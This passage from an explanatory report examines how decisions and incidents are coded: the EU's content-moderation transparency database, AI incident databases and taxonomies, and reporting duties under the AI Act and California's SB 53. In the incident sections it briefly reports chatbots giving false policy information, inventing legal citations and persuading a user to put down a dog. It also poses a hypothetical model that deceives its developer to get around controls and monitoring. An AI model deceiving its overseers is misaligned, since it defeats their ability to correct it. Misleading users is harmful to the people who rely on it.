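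In its suit, Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. It adds that the DMV called no consumers as witnesses and relied almost entirely on one law professor, as KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports. The IIHS name survey can't test the first claim, because its participants had seen no such statements. The owner survey is more relevant, because if Tesla is right about the warnings, the regular Autopilot users surveyed had all seen them. Even so, 42% were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. But the share was even larger among users of Super Cruise, a name California never challenged, so the survey can't show that the word "Autopilot" was the cause.

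The DMV's remedy leaves the name "Full Self-Driving" in use, with "(Supervised)" added to indicate that the driver must supervise. The IIHS name survey did not include the name with or without "(Supervised)", so it can't show whether the addition is enough to correct the impression that "Full Self-Driving" gives.

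## Coded reasons for removing online content: the EU's transparency database

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires a service that removes a post to send the user a statement of reasons. An online platform must also submit a coded copy to a public database. Colorado's attorney general, by contrast, will have to look for patterns in free-text letters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened the database in September 2023. The largest platforms had to report first, and the rest have had to since February 2024.

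In early September 2026, the European Commission's home page for the database showed 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, submitted by 367 active platforms. Of the decisions, 43% were fully automated. Nobody can read more than a tiny sample of the statements, so most of what the public learns from them comes from counting codes.

### One removed post

In this invented example, a student in Lisbon posts a photo of an unopened e-cigarette and offers it for €10. The platform's software flags and removes the photo because the platform's rules ban selling vaping products.

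*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) summarises what Article 17 of the DSA requires in the statement sent to the student: what the platform did, the facts behind the decision, whether the platform used automated tools, the law or contract term it relied on, and how the student can contest the decision. The statement must also be easy to understand and as specific as the circumstances reasonably allow.

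Article 24(5) requires the platform to submit the statement to the database without undue delay and without personal data. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out 35 fields for this copy, eleven of which are always mandatory. Some of the fields for the student's post might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | Removal of content | At least one restriction |
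| Ground | Incompatible with terms and conditions | Yes |
| Term broken, and why | Free text | Yes, if the ground is the terms |
| Facts and circumstances | Free text, up to 5,000 characters | Yes |
| Category | Other violation of provider's terms and conditions | Yes |
| Keyword | Goods/services not permitted to be offered on the platform | No |
| Source | Own voluntary initiative | Yes |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
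| Automated decision | Fully automated | Yes |
| Link to the law or terms | Blank | No |
| Language of the post | Portuguese | No |

The two automation fields cover how a post was found and how the platform decided what to do about it. A platform can answer only yes or no for detection, but it can describe the decision as fully, partially or not automated. A moderator who approves software suggestions every few seconds and one who studies each case for ten minutes could both count as "partially automated". No field records the software's version or the score it gave the post, so an engineer could not reproduce the decision from the record.

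The public copy also leaves out the photo to protect privacy, so outsiders cannot check the code against the post. Kaushal and colleagues found no field for ways to contest the decision either, although the statement sent to the student must include them.

Each row in the European Commission's public search list gives the platform, the type of restriction, the category and the date. For example, one row from July 2026 lists "TikTok", "Visibility" and "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions". Analysing more than single records requires other tools. The Commission's *Explore Data Overview* rates the technical skill needed as low for the dashboard of totals, medium for downloading files, and high for the research interface and analysis software. After 180 days, a statement is available only in the download files and no longer on the search page, according to the Commission's *Data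 Retention Policy* (2024).

The free text can be much more informative than the category. A sample record in the European Commission's *Research API* concerns Amazon listings blocked in Germany in July 2024. The stated reason is that they did not meet the requirements of Germany's law on electrical and electronic equipment. A seller could act on that information, as could a regulator who found the record.

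### Two correct codes for the same photo

The student's platform could also have filed the photo under "unsafe, non-compliant or prohibited products", with the keyword "prohibited or restricted products". Both codes would be correct, so an analyst who searches for only one will miss the posts filed under the other. The same problem arises with diabetic retinopathy in ICD-11.

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, examined this problem across the whole list. They count 17 categories, of which 14 name a type of harmful or illegal content and three are residual:

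- other violation of the provider's terms and conditions
- type of alleged illegal content not specified by the notifier
- not captured by any high-level category.

The Commission's published schema has only 16, because "not captured" appears there as a keyword and not as a category.

Ranucci and colleagues' best evidence is in the schema itself, where the category "other violation" repeats topics that have their own categories. Its keywords include "age-specific restrictions", while "protection of minors" has "age-specific restrictions concerning minors". "Other violation" also includes goods that sellers may not offer on the platform, which overlaps with the category for prohibited products. They see a third overlap between its keywords for nudity and adult sexual material and the category "cyber violence". This overlap is weaker, since most nudity involves no violence, but an intimate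 picture shared without consent can fit both.

Even without these duplicates, the categories would be hard to separate. A platform's terms normally ban fraud, so every scam it removes also violates them. The word "other" suggests that platforms should use the residual category only when nothing else fits, but keywords that repeat the specific categories encourage wider use.

Ranucci and colleagues also tried to measure how well the categories fit platforms' rules. They collected 447 English policy documents from 31 of the largest online services, split them into passages, and had the language model GPT-4.1 assign categories to each passage. Of the model's 6,225 assignments, 1,330 (21.4%) were to "Other violation", more than to any other category. It was also the only category the model assigned to passages from all 31 services.

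These counts are weak evidence. To check the model, one of the researchers, who had no legal training, labelled 75 passages without seeing the model's labels. The researcher agreed with only about three in ten of the categories the model assigned (a precision of 0.298), and the model missed more than half of the categories the researcher chose. With only one annotator, the check can't show how much of the disagreement comes from the model, the annotator or the categories. The study also counts passages of text, not decisions, and platforms may apply one short rule millions of times and another hardly ever.

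Some of the percentages are inconsistent too. The abstract puts unsafe products at 17.5% of assignments for shopping services and 0.2% for adult sites, but the table of results has 20.5% and 0.4%. For effects on civic discourse at Meta's services, the abstract has 9.9% and the table has 15.6%. The table is probably more reliable, because its shares for unsafe products add up to the 708 assignments that the paper reports for that category. Both versions show a large difference between types of service.

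Regardless of the model's results, nearly all the specific categories describe harms, while platforms' terms also cover matters such as who may open an account and how sellers must prove their identity. A platform that suspends a seller for failing to send in a document has no specific category to choose. Ranucci and colleagues propose a new mandatory field for the kind of rule, such as harm-based, commercial, procedural or eligibility-based. They would also let each type of service have some values of its own, in addition to a set shared by all services.

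### The law or the platform's terms

The database has separate fields for the ground of a decision and the category. The ground is either illegal content or content incompatible with the platform's terms. A platform that removes a death threat under its own rules would choose the terms as the ground and could choose "violence" as the category.

Kaushal and colleagues analysed this field in 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited their terms in 99.8% of them and illegality in only 0.2%. The entropy of the field is therefore

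−0.998 log₂ 0.998 − 0.002 log₂ 0.002 ≈ 0.02 bits

out of a possible 1 bit. Someone who guessed "terms" every time, without looking, would be wrong in two cases out of a thousand.

Only 0.2% of the statements in this sample classify the content as illegal, but that is roughly 260,000, and a regulator interested in how platforms apply the law could pick them out at once. For these, the platform also has to name the legal ground and explain why the content was illegal.

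But the other 99.8% may include plenty of illegal content. A platform has good reason to rely on its terms even when a post is illegal, because the same terms can apply in every country while national laws differ. An optional field lets the platform add that content removed under its terms was also illegal. If the platform leaves that field blank, the database records the same ground for a fraudulent advertisement as for a harmless post in the wrong language.

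Google Shopping supplied 52.2% of the statements in the sample and X only 0.03%. Because rejected product listings make up most of the total, the 99.8% figure is also a poor description of social media.

Ranucci and colleagues treat the 99.8% as if it measured use of a residual category, which makes platforms' reporting look much vaguer than it is. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) gives a better measure, which is how often the eight largest social media platforms chose "scope of platform service", then the name of the main residual category. The average was 42.68% in the database's first 100 days and 41.04% in a 100-day period ending in October 2024.

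There were 14 categories at the time. If a platform used the catch-all category for 41% of its statements and the other 13 equally often, the entropy of the category field would be about 3.2 bits, out of a maximum of 3.8. Real platforms use the specific categories unevenly, so the true value is lower, but the category field can still provide far more information than the ground field.

### The new schema of July 2025

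On July 1, 2025, the Commission revised the schema to match new standard templates for platforms' transparency reports, which give totals for a whole period. It renamed the main residual category from "scope of platform service" to "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". The new name is less misleading, since a reader could easily have taken the old one for a specific kind of rule.

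The Commission added categories for consumer information, cyber violence, cyber violence against women, and notices that do not specify the type of illegal content. It dropped the categories "pornography or sexualized content" and "non-consensual behaviour". It also merged the keywords for misinformation, disinformation and foreign manipulation into a single keyword, which does not distinguish an honest mistake from a foreign government's campaign.

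Removing the category for pornography may have enlarged the residual category, "other violation". "Adult sexual material" and "nudity" are now keywords under "other violation", and keywords are optional, so a platform that used to record "pornography" can comply fully with the new schema by recording only "other violation". Greater use of the residual category in 2026 than in 2024 would therefore not show that platforms had become vaguer.

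The Commission publishes a table that matches old labels to new ones, but earlier statements keep their old codes, so anyone comparing the two periods has to merge some categories and leave others out.

### Comparing the database with platforms' own reports

Platforms describe the same decisions in the database and in their transparency reports, so auditors can check one against the other. Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025), in *From Reports to Reality*, did this for Instagram. Their figures for terminated accounts include these:

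| Instagram's report | Terminations in the report | Terminations in the database | Database compared with report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | 41% lower |
| Third | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | 30% lower |
| Fourth | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | 28% higher |

If Instagram had only failed to submit some of its decisions, the database figure should have been lower each time. It was sometimes higher, which suggests that Instagram counted differently in its reports and in the database. Sekwenz and colleagues note that the reports refer to account terminations and the database entries to account restrictions, which may not be the same.

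Platforms' database entries on automation also conflict with their own reports. Tessa, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, review studies that found Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their reports but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. X's reports also mentioned some automation, but its database entries did not.

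The same review gives an example of one term with two meanings. Snapchat recorded notices from "trusted flaggers" before the EU had appointed any, apparently because it used the code for an in-house programme with the same name. Both kinds of flagger report harmful posts, but only the official ones have a status under the DSA. An analyst who counted the code would therefore have attributed the in-house programme's notices to official flaggers.

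The templates of July 2025 should have made such checks easier. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) is the first audit of the new reports. It compares those of the eight largest social media platforms for the second half of 2025 with 630 million statements in the database. All eight platforms had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness, though some did much better than others. Several still submitted conflicting information.

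Platforms varied widely in how quickly they submitted statements. LinkedIn and Snapchat generally submitted them on the day of the decision, and YouTube a day later. TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days and X's was 30.9. X submitted almost nothing in the first 56 days of the period, then gradually worked through the backlog. The law does not define "undue delay" in days, but other platforms report millions of decisions without a wait, so a month's delay is not technically necessary.

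A few numbers are hard to believe. For example, YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. The DSA also counts businesses as users, but adding all 8.5 million Dutch enterprises and 2 million monthly tourists brings the total to only 28.5 million. YouTube's owner, Google, complains in its report that the Commission gives no precise guidance on how to count, and attributes possible overcounting to limits on tracking people across devices.

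These comparisons can show that two figures conflict, but not which one is right. A platform compiles both sets of numbers itself, so it could also make them match even when both are wrong.

### What the records revealed about an election

Regulators hoped the database would help them see how platforms respond to risks such as disinformation before a vote. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues tested whether it did for the European Parliament elections of June 6–9, 2024. They analysed 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted about decisions between March and October.

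The team found no marked change that would suggest platforms had stepped up moderation, such as more removals, faster removals, or a wave of late removals of posts from the election period. The rate at which most platforms submitted statements grew only slightly faster between the vote and the election of the Commission's president in July.

The team then examined eight days on which a platform's activity or delay peaked, and could confidently connect only one to the elections. On that day, September 11, 2024, LinkedIn removed an unusual number of comments as election misinformation, mostly after manual review. Users had posted them in mid-July. LinkedIn had chosen the category "negative effects on civic discourse or elections" for the removals. Without that code, the peak would have been as hard to interpret as the others.

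On May 10, for example, TikTok suspended many accounts for activity outside the platform's intended use. That reason could apply to accounts involved in a political campaign or selling fake watches. In its statements for a peak in late September, Facebook cited a broad section of Meta's terms on what users may share and do.

The platforms may have acted even though the records show no change. A team that watches for false claims, or a fact-checking partnership, may produce no additional removals and therefore no statements. Platforms had described such measures in their risk assessments. The Commission nevertheless opened formal proceedings against Facebook, Instagram and X over risks to elections and civic debate. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues point out that the alleged shortcomings were not visible in the database.

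Some records contained errors. More than 12,000 of TikTok's statements from May 10 listed a removal date earlier than the date of the post. These were only about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a researcher who filters for unusual cases could get a sample full of them.

X reported that 99% of its decisions involved no automation and that it acted on the day of posting, though most of what it removed was synthetic media. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues consider it implausible that moderators spotted deepfakes by eye, within hours, throughout the period. X had reported much the same in the database's first months.

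### A poor list or reluctant platforms?

Vague records could come from a category list that makes specific reporting difficult or from platforms that prefer to reveal little, and there is good evidence for both.

The overlaps and gaps in the schema support the first explanation. The mandatory field for the type of content also has a gap. It has values for text, images, videos, products and so on, but none for an account, so a platform that suspends an account for its general behaviour has to choose "other". The use of a new category, "Consumer information infringements", also supports this explanation. The category did not exist before July 2025, and by September 2026 it was the third most reported in the database. Platforms evidently had many decisions that fitted it, though the totals do not show how they would have coded them before.

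Ranucci and colleagues add that their language model also chose "other violation" more often than any specific category, although it faced no legal risk and had no reason to conceal anything. The annotator agreed with only 12% of the model's assignments to that category, so this otherwise clever test may reflect only the model's mistakes.

A poor list of categories doesn't easily explain why platforms rarely fill in the optional fields, since they can add a keyword even when two categories overlap. The schema has about 70 keywords, and a platform that chose "other violation" for the student's photo could add one to show that the problem was a banned product. In the election study, TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in an optional field, and the other four platforms did so only occasionally.

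Platforms also used the same list differently. The list did not change between the two 100-day periods, but YouTube and Snapchat greatly reduced their use of its main residual category, while Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X increased theirs. Differences in content could explain some of this.

Specific codes can also expose a platform to criticism. LinkedIn's choice of category let outsiders see that it had taken weeks to remove election misinformation, while TikTok's generic codes allowed no such criticism. Even a platform with nothing to hide may notice this difference, and its lawyers may reasonably worry that a specific code could be wrong, whereas "other violation of terms" almost never is. Filling in more fields also costs money and brings the platform little benefit.

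Researchers would need the removed posts to tell the two explanations apart. Article 40 of the DSA lets regulators and approved researchers request data from the largest platforms, and Tessa, Amram and colleagues propose using it to compare database entries with the original content. Suppose researchers obtained 1,000 posts that one platform had recorded as "other violation", along with the rule it applied to each, and two trained coders categorized them independently. If both coders chose the same specific category for 700 posts, the list had a usable category for at least those 700 and the platform did not use it. If the coders also chose "other violation" for most posts, or often disagreed about which specific category applied, the list would be the main problem.

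That experiment would not show why a platform had passed over a better code. An auditor could look for the reason in the platform's internal records. When the software removed the student's photo, it probably stored a label such as "vaping products", because the platform had to apply a particular rule. If that label existed and the platform submitted "other violation" with no keyword, the platform left out detail it had. If the internal label was just as vague, a better public list would not help until the platform made its own labels more specific.

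Getting the data may be the hardest part. In 2025, Tessa, Amram and colleagues described request forms that were hard to find, restrictive conditions, and slow, vague replies from platforms. The Commission has since opened a central portal for requests. It could also run a simpler test by making the keyword mandatory. If platforms then began to enter "nudity" or "goods not permitted", the existing list would have been adequate. If they switched to "not captured by any other keyword", an auditor would again need to see the posts to know whether the platform had chosen the wrong keyword or the list lacked a suitable one.

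## Classifying AI incidents

Online platforms in the EU have to file a coded record each time they remove a post. No comparable duty covers most of the harm that AI systems cause, so the public record of it consists largely of news stories collected by volunteers, researchers and software. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) uses three of these collections: the AI Incident Database, with 1,200 entries; the AIAAIC Repository, which covers "AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies", with 1,478; and the AI Incidents Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, with 7,027. To count these cases by type, someone first has to decide what qualifies as an incident and which codes fit it.

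### One chatbot under four taxonomies

Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and a British Columbia tribunal found it liable, as Bajaj recounts in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). The AI Incident Database includes the case.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes four taxonomies that the database hosts. Two classify harm: the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and the domain taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository. The other two, the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy and MIT's causal taxonomy, classify causes. The codes below are illustrative, not the database's own annotations.

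| Taxonomy | Possible codes for the Air Canada case | What the codes leave out |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm; has occurred; financial loss | Why the chatbot was wrong |
| MIT domain | Misinformation; false or misleading information | The passenger's loss, and why the chatbot was wrong |
| GMF | Goal: answer customers' questions. Method: language model (potential). Failure: invented information (potential) | The passenger's loss |
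| MIT causal | AI; unintentional; after deployment | The passenger's loss and any technical detail |

A consumer agency using the CSET codes could count the case as a financial loss, but could not distinguish it from a loss caused by a faulty trading program. The MIT domain code describes what happened more closely, but it also covers a chatbot that falsely accused someone of a crime.

GMF coders can record the most about the cause, and they mark each label as "known" or "potential", much as ICD-11 has qualifiers for suspected diagnoses. An outsider can rarely mark a cause as "known", because the airline has the technical records. Coders might also interpret the cause differently, with one recording a fault in the model and another a fault in the system around it. Bajaj blames the lack of any check against the airline's actual policies, not the model's accuracy.

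MIT's causal taxonomy has three questions with three possible answers each, which gives 27 combinations, but nearly every chatbot mistake in public use would get the same one. Some cases are also hard to code. When a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented, the cause could be "AI", because the program made them up, or "human", because the lawyer did not check them. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) avoids this choice by letting coders record every failure that contributed. It codes incidents like this one as both "hallucination" and "improper use".

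None of the four taxonomies covers what happens after an incident, so Popchanovska and colleagues built a taxonomy of responses with 32 subcategories. Under its rules, a coder labels court-ordered damages as both a court intervention and compensation. If a company contests liability in court, the coder labels this as litigation instead of denial. An analyst therefore could not tell from the labels whether the airline had accepted responsibility or fought the claim.

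### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database accepts "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of certain rights or damage to property. Its monitor has a separate category, "hazards", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026).

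The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, as an event that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced general-purpose models, uses the term "critical safety incident". Most of its definition also requires harm, but it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and didn't happen during a test designed to provoke it.

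The table applies these definitions to the Air Canada case and two invented ones. In the first invented case, a hospital's AI system recommends a fatal dose, but a nurse notices in time. In the second, an advanced model deceives its developer in the way SB 53 describes, but no one gets hurt.

| Definition | Air Canada refund | Fatal dose caught in time | Deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes, as a near harm | Arguable |
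| OECD incident | Probably | No, but a hazard | No, but probably a hazard |
| EU serious incident | No | No | No |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No | No | Yes |

An official who relied on EU reports would not learn about any of these cases, but an editor at the AI Incident Database could enter at least two. Neither would be making a mistake, because databases need to include near misses to help engineers prevent accidents, while a law that required companies to report every one could overwhelm the authorities with paperwork.

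Even a definition that requires actual harm leaves room for judgement, because news stories often don't report the outcome. In one case that Li and colleagues coded, a chatbot had persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The story did not establish whether that was the wrong decision, so the coders assumed the worst and recorded serious harm to the user. Definitions based on events also exclude harm that builds up gradually, such as a loss of skills among people who rely on AI for years.

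There is no settled rule for counting repeated failures either. If the chatbot had misled 200 passengers in the same way, an editor could record one incident, because there was one fault, or 200, because each passenger lost money. Databases also differ in how closely AI must be involved for an event to count. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, object to AIAAIC listing smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, because no AI application caused it.

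Researchers disagree about which definition is broadest. Sidhu and colleagues describe the OECD's definition as narrower than the AI Incident Database's original one, but Li and colleagues left out the OECD monitor partly because they considered its definition broader. They may disagree because the monitor includes hazards. The monitor's much larger total is therefore poor evidence that the other two databases miss most incidents, especially since software collects its cases while people review theirs.

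*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* argues that so much harm goes unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable minimum for most kinds of harm. That is plausible for totals, but it doesn't make the counts comparable. If journalists write more about deepfakes this year than last, the count can rise without any increase in deepfakes.

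### Deadlines for companies

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident immediately after establishing that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also gives final deadlines, counted from the day the company, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines under SB 53.

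| Law | Event | Latest report |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| AI Act | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |

Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists Article 73 as applicable since August 2, 2026. But Article 73, like the right to an explanation in Article 86, depends on the high-risk rules that the 2026 amendment postponed. Those rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and to systems built into regulated products from August 2, 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital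 Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Companies therefore probably have little to report before December 2027. The amendment also redirects some reports to the EU's central AI Office, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. That requires companies to interpret the definition of a serious incident the same way, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague. The Act required guidance by August 2, 2025, but the Commission did not publish this draft until late September.

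The breach of fundamental rights is the part of the EU definition most relevant to the loan applicant. If a credit model illegally discriminates against women, its provider may have to report that within 15 days, even if nobody has died and no property has been damaged. The authority that receives the report must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. Under the amended Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, these bodies can request documents "in accessible language and machine-readable format", which means lawyers and software must both be able to read the same file.

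California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents in some odd ways. Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, but a model deceiving its developer can count before anyone is hurt. The developer also has to judge whether the deception shows a materially increased risk, and outsiders will rarely have the evidence to challenge that judgement. New York has since adopted California's definition. An earlier version of New York's law set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

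### How well coders agree

Popchanovska and colleagues tested how consistently coders apply their taxonomy of responses. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the reported responses from news articles and gave each of 6,893 records up to five labels. Two people then labelled 300 of these records without seeing the model's labels or each other's.

To compare sets of labels, the team used the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number of different labels that either of them used:

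J = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The Jaccard index (J) is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Suppose one annotator labels a case "court action" and "compensation", and a second chooses those two labels plus "incident reporting" and "user support". They share two of four labels, so J is 0.50. If a model chooses the first three labels, it scores 2/3, or 0.67, against the first annotator and 3/4, or 0.75, against the second. A coder whose labels overlap with those of two others in this way can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other.

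The study found this pattern:

| Pair | Jaccard index, all records pooled | Records with identical labels |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 0.66 | 27.0% |
| Model and first annotator | 0.76 | 48.3% |
| Model and second annotator | 0.81 | 55.0% |

The model agreed with each person at least as well as the two people agreed with each other, so it is reasonable to use it for totals over thousands of records. But this agreement doesn't show that the labels are correct. All three coders worked from the responses the model had extracted, not from the articles, so they could all agree on a label for something that never happened. In a separate check, a different language model judged 86.7% of 375 extracted statements faithful to the source.

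Some of the disagreement may also come from the instructions. Popchanovska and colleagues had written rules for borderline cases, such as whether to code a shutdown as a restriction or as part of a recovery, but the annotators and the model did not receive them. Agreement also varied widely between subcategories. Kappa between the annotators was 0.76 overall, but only 0.17 for "conflict of interest protections".

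Bajaj sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes, and an engineer at Meta independently classified 20 of them. Bajaj reports that the two agreed on all 20, for a kappa of 1.00, and considers this strong evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently.

A match on all 20 incidents is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Two coders who agree on 86% of all such incidents would still match on all 20 about one time in 20, so the result is compatible with a kappa of about 0.82. That would still be good, but the sample provides very little evidence about any single class. It covered five classes, with an average of four incidents each, and coders who agreed on only 47% of the incidents in a class would still match on four out of four about one time in 20.

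A bigger problem is that the engineer who served as a rater had written one of the papers on silent AI failures that Bajaj builds on, as Bajaj discloses. Two specialists in the same small field may share habits that aren't in the written definitions. For example, both raters classified two cases of invented legal advice or citations by their legal consequences, though they could have classified them by the model's error. A regulator's analyst with the same definitions might have chosen the error. A better test would use several independent raters and many more incidents.

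*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how engineers sorted serious failures of Microsoft's AI services into four causes. A second round of labelling for 31 of the failures gave a kappa of 0.89. Even with this slightly larger sample, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 1.00. If an incident had several causes, the engineers chose the one that appeared first in the summary, much as ICD-11 coders use the condition listed first when other rules don't settle the choice. This makes coders agree more often, but the first cause may not be the most important.

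Coders who agree on engineers' reports may agree less often on the news stories that the public reads. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents into 20 categories of security risk or mark them as out of scope. Most descriptions came from security advisories, but 342 came from AIAAIC and read like news stories. According to the study, its counts for the harms in these stories rest on weaker measurement.

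### Written for experts

Li and colleagues list the intended audiences of 14 taxonomies of AI risks and harms. Only AIAAIC's is described as being for a broad audience that includes the general public. GMF is for technical experts, and CSET's framework is for the AI community. Most of the others are for researchers, developers or policymakers.

The list also describes how each taxonomy was developed, and none of the methods is a comprehension test with lay readers. AIAAIC's taxonomy went through expert consultation, a trial on 39 incident reports and a review by a wider community. Such a review can catch confusing terms, but it doesn't show whether the Air Canada passenger could find the right category for his case. Li and colleagues planned to turn their taxonomies into a short non-technical document and test it with members of the public.

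Even a clear taxonomy is of limited use to people who can't see how incidents were coded. When Agarwal and Nene compared the databases, AIAAIC made its data on harms available only to premium members.

Anyone can submit an incident to AIAAIC or the AI Incident Database, whose editors review submissions before adding them. The OECD monitor takes its cases from the news, and Agarwal and Nene reported that it did not accept open submissions. Reports under Article 73 of the AI Act come from the system's provider, but SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. A person who believes a company has broken the AI Act can complain to an authority, but this procedure is separate from incident reporting.

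The people harmed by AI systems are often not their users. Li and colleagues coded 499 incidents involving generative AI, and most harmed someone who had not chosen to interact with the system, such as a woman whose face appeared in a deepfake. The company that made the tool may never learn about her. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting form focuses narrowly on users in its question about who was affected, so it may not capture her case well even if the company learns of it.

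People also notice failures that software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They found little research on how to help members of the public report incidents without technical knowledge. A form for the public could start with what happened and what harm it caused, and someone with access to the system could then identify the cause.

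### One common scheme or several

The OECD has proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, which it hopes will serve as a global benchmark. The framework covers the affected groups, how the system was used, how autonomous it was and whether several systems were involved. People reporting an incident also state whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor, and can choose more specific causes such as human error, intentional misuse and overreliance.

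Existing databases have few fields in common, which makes a shared scheme attractive. Agarwal and Nene propose 26 public fields for every incident and check which ones the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC already have. Only five appear in both: the identifier, title, date, developer and deployer (the organisation using the system). Neither has a field for severity, cause or software version. This comparison slightly understates what the AI Incident Database covers, because its optional taxonomies include causes and types of harm. But no one has applied any of these taxonomies to the entire database, so an analyst comparing causes with harms has to leave out many incidents.

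Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between definitions and taxonomies. Companies need consistent definitions because their legal duties depend on them, and conflicting definitions between countries cause difficulties. Several taxonomies can coexist because they can classify different things, such as the harm a system caused and the reason it failed. The Air Canada case supports this, because the CSET and GMF codes overlap very little and an analyst could use both.

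A detailed common list of causes also lets whoever reports an incident assign blame, a problem that a list of harms largely avoids. If Air Canada had filled in the OECD form, it could have chosen "overreliance", which would have put part of the blame on the passenger for believing the chatbot. The European Commission's form instead has open questions such as "What is the likely cause?" and leaves firm conclusions to a later report. A company can answer these questions vaguely, but it doesn't have to pick a cause before it has investigated.

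A single scheme is easiest to defend if it records only a short set of shared facts: the date, the system and its version, the harm, who suffered it, and how sure the reporter is of each. Specialists could add their own codes for causes. Even the shared facts need careful definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that "end date" on the Commission's form could mean the day the company fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

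Codes for causes and technologies also go out of date faster. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a list of methods from before 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The problem has already returned with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) finds that the OECD monitor, AIAAIC and the MIT AI Incident Tracker have no required field for how an agent failed. Each of its own records must name at least one failure mechanism from a list or state that the case falls outside it.

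Harm codes last longer, since a financial loss is the same harm whichever program caused it, but they aren't permanent. Li and colleagues had to add "overburdening ecosystems" after magazines closed their online submission forms because they were receiving too many AI-generated stories. Lists drawn up from theory can have gaps from the start. MIT's list of ways to reduce AI risk, compiled from 13 published frameworks, had no separate category for lawsuits, fines or denials. Popchanovska and colleagues added nine subcategories, which together received between 36.9% and 41.9% of the labels in each database, though news stories probably overrepresent court cases.

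Every revision of the codes makes it harder to compare new records with old ones, as happened when the EU changed its codes for content moderation. Language models have reduced this problem because they can quickly reclassify thousands of old cases under a new list. But they need the original reports, since a case coded only as "other" has no details to reclassify it by. Popchanovska and colleagues could not recover the full text of some entries because the articles had disappeared or the websites were inaccessible, so maintainers who want to update a database's codes should keep their own copies of the reports.

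## One decision record shown differently to each reader

An organisation can keep one detailed record of each decision and derive a version for each kind of reader, much as an incident database that keeps its original reports can sort them again whenever its codes change. After refusing the woman who wants a van, the bank would send her a letter about her two months of invoices, give the regulator's analysts a row of codes, and let its engineer see the inputs, the model version and the cut-off. The bank would not need to pick one level of detail for all of them, but someone would still have to decide what goes into the record and how much of it each reader sees.

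### From the GDPR to a sentence

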